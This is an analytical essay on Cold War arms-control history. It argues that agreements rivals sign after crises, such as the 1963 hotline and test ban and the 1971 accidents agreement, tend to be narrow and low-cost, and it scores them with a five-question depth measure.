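# Why Crisis-Born Agreements Between Rivals Tend to Be Narrow and Low-Cost

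## What does it mean for an agreement between rivals to be narrow and low-cost?

Some agreements between rival states limit or abolish weapons. Others don't restrict weapons but create a telephone line between two capitals, require each side to announce its missile tests, or set rules for warships that meet at sea. Agreements of this second kind have sometimes come soon after a crisis. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

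Cases like the hotline suggest that when a shock leads rivals to sign an agreement, it rarely touches either side's core advantage, meaning the capability or position a state relies on to stay ahead of its rival or safe from it, such as a larger missile force or a technological lead. To make this claim testable, an agreement counts as crisis-born only if there is evidence that the shock brought it about, either because a government changed its position or because negotiators cited the event. An agreement is narrow when it covers few activities, usually communication or accidents. It is low-cost when it requires little money, disclosure or change in behaviour and is easy to leave.

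Narrow agreements are usually low-cost, but broad ones can be too. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* includes a 1973 pact in which Washington and Moscow promised to refrain from the threat or use of force against each other. The promise was very broad, but it did not require either side to scrap weapons or admit inspectors.

The term "core advantage" could also make the claim impossible to disprove. If a government gives up a weapon after a crisis, a defender of the claim can always reply that the weapon never mattered. Researchers can avoid this by first working out what each side relied on, using its budgets, plans and statements from before the shock, and only then looking at what it signed. They also have to test each side separately, because a limit can hurt one party and suit the other. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article on why states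 negotiate limits, gives the example of the naval agreements between the world wars, in which the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan.

### Risk reduction and limits on weapons

A risk-reduction measure makes accidents or misreadings less likely without limiting weapons or technology. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament, distinguishes risk reduction from arms control by the kind of war each is meant to prevent. Risk reduction deals with misperception and miscommunication, which could start a nuclear war that nobody intended. Arms control stabilises the balance of forces so that neither side races to build more weapons or sees a gain in a deliberate first strike.

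An agreement's obligations are a better guide to how narrow and low-cost it is than its label, because sources use terms such as "risk reduction" differently. UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a compendium from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, includes cuts in stockpiles alongside hotlines and advance notice of launches. If the term were that broad, every agreement between nuclear rivals would count as risk reduction, and the claim would be empty. A label can also make an agreement sound more modest than it is. Russia Matters lists the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe under "confidence-building measures", although the treaty set equal ceilings on the tanks, heavy artillery and combat aircraft that the two alliances could deploy between the Atlantic and the Urals.

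An agreement that leaves the number of forces unchanged is not automatically low-cost. Davis (1988), in *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region*, distinguished structural arms control, which affects the size and composition of forces, from operational arms control, which affects what forces do and how ready they are. He thought operational measures could add substantially to NATO's security. For example, a rule that kept armoured divisions far from a border would destroy no tanks but might still take away the capability an army most relied on.

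### Depth, and why good compliance proves little

Political scientists use the term "depth" for how much an agreement requires of its members. The term came out of a debate about compliance. In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law observed that states mostly keep their treaties and that hardly anyone punishes violations. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, concluded that violations are rarely deliberate and that governments could usually deal with them without sanctions, by settling disputes over unclear wording, giving technical and financial help, and making behaviour more transparent.

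A high rate of compliance with treaties may show only that the treaties required little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) illustrates this with a story about school orchestras. A school-board member wants to know whether cuts in music funding do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a rival district that cut nothing. She counts equally few wrong notes in both and decides that rehearsals make no difference. But she has not considered that an under-rehearsed orchestra can avoid embarrassment by choosing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments choose their treaties too, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to be broken.

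The depth of an agreement is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and colleagues propose two rough stand-ins, the situation on the day of signature and the trend of the years before it. For a state that was adding a hundred missiles a year, a freeze at current numbers is shallow by the first measure but deep by the second. For a state that had already stopped building, it is shallow by both.

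Their model shows why depth and punishment go together. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and could both gain by cutting them. Each would gain still more, for a while, by cheating as the other complied. Let B be what a country gains from the treaty in each period, G the extra it gets from one period of cheating, and δ the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. If the other side responds to cheating by suspending the treaty for T periods, the standard condition for the treaty to hold is

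G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. The sum in brackets is then about 1.85 for a two-period suspension, and it never exceeds 19, however long the suspension lasts. In their model, G rises much faster than B as the cuts deepen. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent tariff cut, but beyond a cut of 37.19 percent, even the permanent collapse of the treaty would not be enough. States that cannot or will not punish hard will therefore settle for shallow treaties and comply with them at high rates.

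A telephone line avoids this problem almost entirely. Neither government gains anything by secretly cutting it, so G is close to zero and no punishment is needed. The line can still be valuable, since in a crisis it could matter more than having a few hundred fewer missiles. Downs and colleagues do not object to shallow agreements as such, only to treating them as a model for demanding ones.

The American arms record mostly fits the suspicion of Downs and colleagues. They point out that the hotline agreement and the agreement to announce missile launches regulate no weapons. The treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed forbade things that neither superpower had cost-effective plans to do, and no one reported a breach in four decades. The 1972 treaty on missile defences came when neither side had the technology or the budget for a major system. SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range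 nuclear forces, cut launchers but allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

The treaties at the end of the Cold War are awkward for this argument. They abolished a class of missiles in Europe, shrank conventional forces and cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, with no formal provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit these treaties look deep, but doubt that they were, because depth is measured against what the Soviet Union would have built without them, and the Soviet Union was collapsing. That doubt is fair, but it could be used to dismiss almost any counterexample from those years. More importantly, they concede that their argument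 loses its force if situations that tempt states to cheat are much rarer than game theorists assume, and they see no easy way to find out how common such situations are.

### Five questions for every agreement

Estimating what a state would have done without the agreement is slow, and careful people may disagree about the answer. A cruder measure is the number of yes answers to five yes-or-no questions, which can be applied the same way to every case.

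1. Does it limit a capability? Yes, if a party must give up something it has, drop something it planned to build, or abandon a military position on which it relied. A ban on weapons nobody wants earns a no.
2. Does it require inspection? Yes, if one side lets the other's people or instruments in. Satellites that watch without permission do not count.
3. Does it disclose secrets? Yes, if a party must reveal numbers, locations, designs or weaknesses that it would otherwise hide.
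4. Does it cost much? Yes, if a party must scrap, cancel or stop something valuable. The price of cables and meetings does not count.
5. Does it bind against exit? Yes, if the commitment is legally binding and a party can leave only after a fixed notice or at a stated penalty.

The first question is about narrowness and the other four are about cost. Inspection and disclosure have separate questions because Coe and Vaynman (2019) found in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that most Cold War agreements between the superpowers covered only arms that each side could monitor on its own. An inspector checking that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Letting inspectors in therefore counts as a cost, even if the government spends no money.

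Two hypothetical rivals each have 1,000 missile launchers and a funded plan to reach 1,400. After a scare, they might set up a telephone link between their defence ministries, which either side could stop answering at any time. Or they might agree to a cap of 800 launchers each, under which each side would destroy 200 launchers, disclose the locations of the rest, allow inspectors into its silos and give a year's notice before leaving. The table also includes a cap of 1,500, which each side would check by satellite.

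| Question | Telephone link | Cap of 800 with inspectors | Cap of 1,500 checked by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits a capability? | No | Yes | No |
| Requires inspection? | No | Yes | No |
| Discloses secrets? | No | Yes | No |
| Costs much? | No | Yes | No |
| Binds against exit? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The cap of 1,500 and the telephone link are almost equally low-cost, because neither government has to change its plans, though a newspaper would report the cap as arms control and the link as a gesture.

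There is good precedent for measuring an agreement's depth by counting its provisions. In *The design of international trade agreements*, Dür, Baccini and Elsig (2014) adopted the 1996 definition of depth and scored 587 trade agreements from 0 to 7 on the provisions they contained. Clauses that only expressed a desire to open markets did not count. A second measure, which used 48 variables and weighted provisions unequally, correlated with the simple count at 0.90.

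Scoring agreements by adding up answers to questions about their design is riskier for crises than for trade. With only a dozen or so crises and no second team of coders to catch mistakes, one wrong answer matters far more. The questions also overlap, since a binding cap nearly always requires a side to give something up and an inspector nearly always sees something secret. The total therefore exaggerates the difference between a hotline and a real limit, and the pattern of answers deserves as much attention as the sum. The question about exit may even run opposite to the others, because Baccini, Dür and Elsig found in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* that deep trade agreements tend to be more flexible. Lippert scored agreements on conventional arms since the First World War by how much they delegate to outside bodies, and found only a weak correlation between the total and the agreement's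 success.

### Tying an agreement to a crisis

A treaty that follows a crisis was not necessarily caused by it. Downs and colleagues list the arms control and related agreements that the United States signed after 1945. It signed at least one in eleven of the fourteen years from 1967 to 1980, never going as long as three years without one. Any alarming event in those years was therefore soon followed by an agreement, whether or not the two were related. Dates also don't show whether an agreement was shallow or deep. Between 25 and 29 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a code for naval encounters, a freeze on missile launchers, a treaty on missile defences and a declaration of principles. Judging by dates alone, an incident that April could be credited with all four.

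The link between an event and an agreement can be direct, delayed or absent. It is direct when a government dropped an objection or took up a proposal because of the event, or its negotiators cited the event, and the agreement came out of the talks that followed. It is delayed when the event changed a government's position but the agreement had to wait years for something else as well, such as a new leader or a second shock. It is absent when there is no record of a change of position or a citation, however close the dates. A change of position is better evidence than a citation, because leaders like to cite a recent disaster in support of things they already wanted.

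### What would count against the claim

Deep agreements directly linked to a crisis would contradict the claim. Because there are few relevant cases, two or three that scored four or five, including a yes on the first question, would be enough to show that "rarely" is wrong. Agreements with a delayed link would be weaker evidence against the claim, since something besides the shock had helped produce them.

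If rivals' agreements from calm years are also shallow, the claim that crisis-born agreements are shallow could be true but explain nothing. This is a real danger, because the record that Downs and colleagues describe is shallow nearly throughout, with or without a crisis. For example, Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to announce launches of their long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead, and in 1989 to give notice of one major strategic exercise a year. Both agreements would score close to zero for depth. If no shock prompted them, they belong in the comparison group, and crisis-born agreements would have to score lower than that group before anyone could say that the crisis itself makes agreements small. Otherwise rivalry explains the smallness, and a crisis can at most determine when rivals sign.

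## What did the Cuban missile crisis lead Washington and Moscow to sign?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two governments came close to war. Within ten months they had signed a memorandum that set up the hotline and a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The memorandum fits the claim about crisis-born agreements so closely that it is a weak test of that claim. The treaty fits much less well, because it ended the atmospheric testing that both governments had been doing on a large scale.

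### Eleven hours for a letter

On 26 October the Soviet leader, Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, offered President John F. Kennedy a way out of the crisis. Soviet ships would carry no weapons to Cuba, the United States would promise not to invade, and the Soviet military specialists on the island would then have no reason to stay. A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. The embassy translated it, and the White House received the text at 9:15 p.m., about eleven and a half hours later. Before the Americans had finished drafting a reply, a harsher message arrived, demanding that they remove their own missiles from Turkey.

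The leaders avoided the delay by speaking in public. On 28 October Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered Moscow's broadcast message because the official text had not yet reached him. The White House gave his answer to the press at 4:35 p.m., and the State Department sent the telegram to Moscow at 5:03.

Go-betweens were quicker but less reliable. John Scali, an American television journalist, brought the White House a settlement proposal after meetings with Aleksandr Feklisov, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy. Historians long assumed that the Kremlin had sent Feklisov to test the idea. In 1989, Feklisov told a conference in Moscow that the proposal had come from Scali, according to a Wilson Center bulletin. If he was right, Kennedy's advisers may have mistaken an American's suggestion for a Soviet offer.

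Faster delivery would not have solved everything. Khrushchev spent much of his letter arguing that the missiles in Cuba were defensive, and Kennedy would not have believed this even if the letter had reached him at ten in the morning instead of nine at night.

### What the memorandum contained

Delegates of the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963. It has three short paragraphs of main text, with the details in a technical annex. A telegraph cable would carry messages between Washington and Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier would let the operators coordinate their work and would take over if the cable failed.

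The hotline carried printed text between teleprinters, not calls on the red telephone seen in films, because officials worried that leaders might misunderstand each other's speech. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and the receiving side translated. Each government gave the other four sets of its own teleprinters, with spare parts for a year, free of charge. The Soviet Union also bought four encoding machines from the United States. Each side prepared the tapes that enciphered its own messages and delivered those tapes through its embassy in the other capital. Because the operators used each tape only once, neither side had to show the other its more sensitive ciphers. The Soviet Union paid to lease the line from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for Washington to London, and they split the cost of the section between London and Helsinki.

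The link was for heads of government. Each side promised to keep its own end running and to deliver the other leader's messages promptly to its own leader. The memorandum reserved the link for "time of emergency" but did not define an emergency, and it had no withdrawal clause. It did not require either side to send or answer messages, or to report an accident with a nuclear weapon. The two countries did not agree to report such accidents until 1971, when they also agreed to add satellite circuits.

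### Proposals from before the crisis

The idea of a direct link was several years old by then. Around 1960 Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, wrote an open letter to the two leaders, which *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* quotes. He asked for a telephone line open 24 hours a day, with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war. Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, also proposed a link, but objections from colleagues, the American military and the Kremlin delayed it.

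Both governments had meanwhile proposed better communications as part of much larger plans. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* reprints the State Department's history of these proposals. In September 1961 Kennedy presented the United Nations with a disarmament programme that included advance notice of military manoeuvres, observation posts at transport centres and air bases, and a commission to study risks such as "failure of communication". The American draft treaty of April 1962 added "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. In July the Soviet Union included a similar provision in its own draft, along with exchanges of military missions. But both drafts were plans for general and complete disarmament, and Moscow would not separate its risk measures from the rest, so a communications link would have to wait until the superpowers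 agreed to disarm.

The crisis led the United States to stop treating its proposals as a package. On 12 December 1962 it gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a paper on reducing the risk of war, and said that governments could adopt the measures separately. Six months later both sides signed an agreement on just one of them, the communications link. The change in the American position makes the hotline a crisis-born agreement, even though Kennedy (1963), in his statement on the day of the signing, called the link a "limited but practical step forward" and did not mention Cuba. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* likewise traces the idea to the 1950s and credits the crisis with bringing it about.

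Washington and Moscow chose the hotline, the measure in their plans that required the least of them. They left out observation posts, advance notice of manoeuvres and military missions, each of which would have shown one side something about the other's forces. They even left out the line to the UN Secretary-General.

### What the hotline was used for

The link opened on 30 August 1963. Its first important use came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when, according to the State Department's history, the United States used it to keep Moscow from misunderstanding the movements of American warships in the Mediterranean. The two governments used it again during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and in October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Russia against interfering in the American election.

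The State Department concluded that the link had "proved its worth", but it was judging its own government's messages, and nobody can know whether Soviet commanders would otherwise have misread the fleet in 1967. *Beyond the Hotline* quotes a broader argument made later by Robert McNamara, who was secretary of defence in both 1962 and 1967. He said that arms reductions would leave tens of thousands of warheads in place for decades, so better crisis management was essential to reducing the risk of war.

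Static and bad weather sometimes disabled the hotline, as Time's *Untangling the Hot Line* reported, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed through the cable. The two governments also used other channels. In 1973, after President Richard Nixon had spoken sharply about the Soviet Union at a news conference, his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, telephoned the Soviet ambassador in Washington, according to records at the National Security Archive. By then the two governments could communicate faster than in 1962, but the hotline was only part of the reason.

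### Two drafts of a test ban

The test ban had a longer and more difficult history. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces it through declassified American documents. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fallout from a 1954 American test in the Pacific reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protests spread around the world. The three governments stopped testing in late 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban. The Soviet Union started testing again in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within two weeks.

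The main obstacle to banning all nuclear tests was telling underground explosions from earthquakes. A test in the air produces sound waves and radioactive debris that instruments can detect from other countries. In September 1961 American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion of a new Soviet test series almost at once. A small underground test produces a tremor that can look like a natural one, and the United States held that someone might have to visit the site to tell which it was.

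On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the missile crisis, the United States and Britain presented two draft test-ban treaties. One banned all tests and required international control posts and on-site inspections. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and required no inspections. According to the UN transcript, the American delegate in Geneva said that his government preferred the full ban but would sign the partial one. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both. London and Washington had already proposed a similar ban, on tests in the air and under water, in April 1959, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

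### Eight inspections or three

From then on, the dispute over a full ban was mostly about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford give the figures.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1961 | 20, or as few as 12 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | None, for a ban that left out underground tests | None |

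The American figure of 20 inspections was meant to cover a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors a year. The US Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes in 1958, and its work was so secret that the mistake went uncorrected for years. By the summer of 1962, new seismic research had found fewer tremors that could be confused with explosions. Moscow argued that this made inspections unnecessary. Washington lowered its figure but insisted that some inspections were needed to deter cheating.

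The two sides came closest to agreeing on inspections just after the missile crisis. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he accepted inspections in principle, and that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat on 30 October that two to four a year would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter, Alexander Akalovsky, backed him up. At talks in New York in January the Americans and British asked for eight to ten, and the Soviet side offered two or three. Kennedy had privately authorised his chief disarmament official, William Foster, to settle for five, but the Soviet delegates would not discuss any number other than their own. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

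Burr and Montford doubt that the sides would have reached a treaty even if they had closed the gap, which was only two inspections a year. They had not agreed on how the inspections would work, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff and many senators opposed a full ban. Khrushchev also had reasons to fear inspectors. The KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who passed military secrets to the West, and senior Americans had said openly that inspections would be useful for intelligence. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position".

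The final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963. Averell Harriman, the American envoy, reported that Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of two or three inspections. According to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian at the State Department, Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing and accepted a ban in three environments without inspection. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. Each could check the others' compliance with its own instruments. Underground tests remained legal as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains.

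### How much of this was due to Cuba?

The missile crisis spurred the talks. On 28 October 1962 Khrushchev told Kennedy that he wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy answered the same day. "Perhaps now, as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress," he wrote, and he named a test ban as one of his priorities. Both passages appear in another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian. Burr and Montford also find that the danger increased both sides' interest in a treaty.

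Yet Khrushchev went on rejecting a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. Secret letters between the leaders helped change his mind, as did a speech on 10 June in which Kennedy called for reduced tensions and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. China was another reason. Harriman thought Khrushchev, who was then quarrelling openly with Beijing, wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would stand alone in refusing. Kennedy hoped a treaty would put pressure on China's bomb programme. The treaty still counts as crisis-born, since both leaders tied the talks to the crisis and the agreement came out of the negotiations that followed. But its link to the crisis is much weaker than the hotline's, and a treaty might well have come without Cuba.

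### What the treaty cost each arsenal

Judging by the number of tests, the treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. By September 1961 the United States had carried out close to 200 tests, and a Soviet diplomat put his country's total at 70. The two countries together carried out more than 200 in 1961 and 1962. After the treaty neither tested in the atmosphere again, but underground testing increased, according to an EBSCO reference article. The United States carried out roughly 1,000 tests over the whole Cold War and the Soviet Union roughly 700, so well over half of the combined total came after 1963.

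The ban still had drawbacks for the United States. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs argued that the country could keep its nuclear superiority only by testing "in all environments". Partly to win their support, the government kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and Pacific test sites ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice. That programme ran until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion. Underground tests were also more expensive, and the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the expense helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

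The Soviet Union probably gave up more in one area, bombs too large to test underground. In October 1961 it had exploded a 50-megaton device, about 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and Soviet officials were interested in one twice that size.

McNamara's advice to Kennedy suggests that the partial ban left the core American advantage intact. In July 1962, before the missile crisis, he told Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. He thought even a full ban would probably favour the United States, because it was ahead in small, high-yield warheads.

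### Scoring the two agreements

| Question | Hotline memorandum | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits a capability? | No | Yes: both sides gave up atmospheric testing |
| Requires inspection? | No | No |
| Discloses secrets? | No | No |
| Costs much? | No | Yes, but only just |
| Binds against exit? | No | Yes: three months' notice |
| Score | 0 | 3 |

The treaty's answers on capability and cost are doubtful. Both governments kept their weapons and went on improving them, so a stricter scorer could answer no to both and give the treaty 1 point. But the Joint Chiefs wanted the atmospheric tests, and both sides had recently run large series of them, so yes is the fairer answer to both. That gives the treaty 3 points, short of the 4 or 5 that would count against the claim, because the signatories dropped inspection, the most intrusive part of the full ban.

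How deep the treaty was depends on the baseline. It changed very little when it was signed, since Kennedy had already promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric testing. Compared with the testing of 1961 and 1962, though, it stopped a great deal. The tests by France and China, which refused to sign, are a rough guide to what the superpowers might have done without it. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980.

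The treaty helped public health much more than it slowed the arms race. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 American government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The State Department judged that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons", a line the Nuclear Museum also quotes.

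## What did the 1971 accidents agreement and the 1987 risk reduction centres require?

The 1963 hotline let the two leaders exchange messages but did not require them to send any. Washington and Moscow first accepted such a requirement on 30 September 1971, when they agreed to notify each other after a nuclear accident or a suspicious reading on their warning systems. In 1987 they agreed to open two nuclear risk reduction centres, through which officials would exchange notices about missiles. Neither agreement limited weapons, and both were much narrower than what had first been proposed.

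### The 1971 agreement, article by article

The 1971 agreement has nine short articles, reproduced in full in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). An official summary posted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) groups them into domestic safeguards, immediate notice of dangerous incidents, and advance notice of some missile launches.

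Under Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, each side promises to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons "as it deems necessary". A government that thought its safeguards good enough could do nothing and still comply. Neither side gets the right to inspect the other's safeguards.

Article 2 is stricter. If an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war, the two sides must notify each other immediately. The side that owns the weapon must also try at once to make it harmless or destroy it. Both duties apply only if the incident could lead to war, so a government could keep quiet about an accident at home that nobody abroad would mistake for an attack.

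Article 3 comes closest to requiring either side to reveal a secret. Each must notify the other when its missile-warning system detects unidentified objects, or when something interferes with that system or its communications, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. A government that reported interference would reveal that its radars could be blinded. But each government decides for itself whether the risk is serious enough to report, and it has to decide while the unidentified objects might still be the rival's missiles. Commanders would be preparing to retaliate if they believed the alarm, and might see no reason to disclose a fault if they didn't.

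Article 4 of the 1971 agreement requires advance notice of a planned missile launch only if the missile will fly beyond the launching country's territory and towards the other party. No notice was needed for a Soviet test that began and ended inside the Soviet Union, or for an American missile fired from Florida into the South Atlantic.

In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 obliges each side to act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. Each side may also inform the other or ask for information, but the other has no duty to reply. Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages. The remaining articles provide for consultations, give the agreement unlimited duration and bring it into force on signature. The agreement does not provide for inspections or include a withdrawal procedure.

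On the day they signed the accidents agreement, the two governments also signed an agreement adding satellite circuits to the hotline. The upgrade mattered because Article 6 of the accidents agreement relied on the hotline for the most urgent warnings, and the line had proved unreliable. A warning about an accidental launch is useful only while the missile is in the air, about half an hour for a flight between the two countries.

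In June 1985 American and Soviet representatives signed a "common understanding" about the 1971 agreement and another about the treaty on missile defences. An American official said they "break no new ground", the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*.

### An agreement without a crisis

Both of the 1971 agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, where the superpowers had been discussing long-range missiles and missile defences since 1969. Early in the talks, the delegations found that they were both worried about accidental war. They set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline, and the groups had settled the main points by the summer of 1971. The U.S. Department of State traces the agreements to these discussions and mentions no particular accident or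 confrontation, so on that evidence no crisis prompted them.

Washington was at first unwilling to sign the accidents agreement separately from the rest of SALT, but President Richard Nixon reversed this position in 1971. In July 1970 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the American delegation had instructions not to separate anything from the rest of the talks. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), dated 4 August, authorised the delegation to conclude the agreement "without waiting for the completion of other agreements in SALT", although the government had to consult its allies and Congress before signing. The memorandum gives no reason for the change.

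Washington had made a similar concession after the missile crisis, when it separated the hotline from its disarmament plans. It made the 1971 concession without a crisis, which suggests that rivals can reach this kind of agreement by settling the easy part of a difficult negotiation separately.

### The Soviet idea about third countries

The Soviet delegation had wanted to cover more than accidents. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation and had earlier promoted the hotline inside the State Department, told Nixon in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1970) that his team would soon present its views on accidents, unauthorised launches and "provocative attack". The last term meant an attack by a third country that could draw the superpowers into war with each other. The Soviet chief delegate, Vladimir Semenov, had called for measures against such attacks, some of them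 joint, but the only concrete one he named was a limit on where submarines carrying nuclear missiles could patrol. This would have restricted forces on which both countries relied, and it does not appear in the 1971 text.

Washington was wary of joint arrangements, and in May 1970 it had Smith's delegation revise a draft statement to avoid any "implication of possible establishment of joint systems" for dealing with accidental launches, according to a document at the National Security Archive.

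Semenov then handed Smith a note at a concert. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kissinger telling Dobrynin on 9 July that the note seemed almost to suggest an alliance between the two countries against others that had committed provocative acts. Kissinger expected no great trouble over the technical means of notification, but he said the cooperative arrangements would significantly change the postwar international order. Dobrynin replied that the delegation in Vienna had drafted the wording and that he had doubts about it himself. He said that if the Americans wanted an agreement without the clause, Moscow would not hold things up.

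Kissinger said that Nixon considered the political side of the note its most important aspect, too important for SALT, and that the two governments should handle it at a higher level. He then used this to press for a summit meeting. On 20 July, according to *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, he offered to separate questions that concerned only the two countries, such as unauthorised missile launches or mass flights of bombers, from those that affected third countries. He said a "limited technical agreement" on the first group might be possible, and the 1971 agreement roughly fits that description.

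China was probably the country that both men had in mind. It had nuclear weapons and had fought Soviet troops on their common border in 1969. In June 1970, Kissinger reported a related Soviet idea, that a limited agreement should confine missile defences to stopping attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the sentence, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. His remark concerned missile defences, so it is only indirect evidence about the clause on provocative attacks. An agreement that looked like a pact against China would also have been hard to explain to Britain and France, which had their own nuclear weapons. The preamble of the signed text describes the agreement as "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country".

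Some of the Soviet idea survived in weaker form. Article 2 could cover an unexplained detonation caused by a third country, so the superpowers might have to tell each other about it, but they did not promise to respond together.

### Two senators and the alarms of 1983

The risk reduction centres began as a proposal from Congress. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, set up a working group on avoiding an unintended nuclear war. Its 1983 interim report called for centres that would "maintain a 24 hour watch" for events that could lead to nuclear incidents (Gottemoeller and Zhukov 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). The two sides would use them to explain actions the other might misread, to stay in contact if terrorists acquired a nuclear weapon, and to discuss nuclear doctrines and forces. President Ronald Reagan had also proposed confidence-building measures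 in 1982, two days after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev died.

The most dangerous autumn since 1962 came several months after the senators' report. On 1 September Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. On 26 September a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missile launches, and a colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November Soviet officials misread communications from Able Archer 83, a NATO nuclear exercise, as signs that the United States was ready to strike, and Soviet forces raised their readiness.

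Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that these events gave Washington more reason to reduce nuclear risks and led Nunn and Warner to sponsor Senate Resolution 329 in 1984, which urged Reagan to negotiate on the centres. The airliner incident may well have had that effect, since the whole world knew about it. The other two alarms are less likely to have influenced the Americans. Gottemoeller and Zhukov themselves report that American leaders did not know how frightened the Kremlin had been, and that the intelligence agencies studied it thoroughly only in 1990. The passage they quote from the resolution mentions general dangers such as miscalculation and nuclear terrorism, not the events of 1983.

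On the Soviet side, the evidence comes from the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a Communist Party official. After the airliner's destruction, he wrote that the world could "fall victim to a nervous breakdown" of one of the superpower leaders. He later became chief foreign policy adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the experience may have contributed to Gorbachev's search for nuclear restraint.

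Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Geneva in November 1985 to let experts explore the idea. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the experts met informally in May and August 1986. The leaders approved formal negotiations at Reykjavik that October, and the negotiators met in January and May 1987. The meetings took six days in all. At the signing on 15 September 1987, Reagan and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, both thanked Nunn and Warner by name, but neither mentioned the alarms of 1983 (Reagan Library, 1987). Any link to the crisis is therefore thinly documented and at most a delayed one. The proposal was older than the alarms, and it advanced only after the Soviet Union had a new leader and the two sides had held a summit.

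### What the centres could not do

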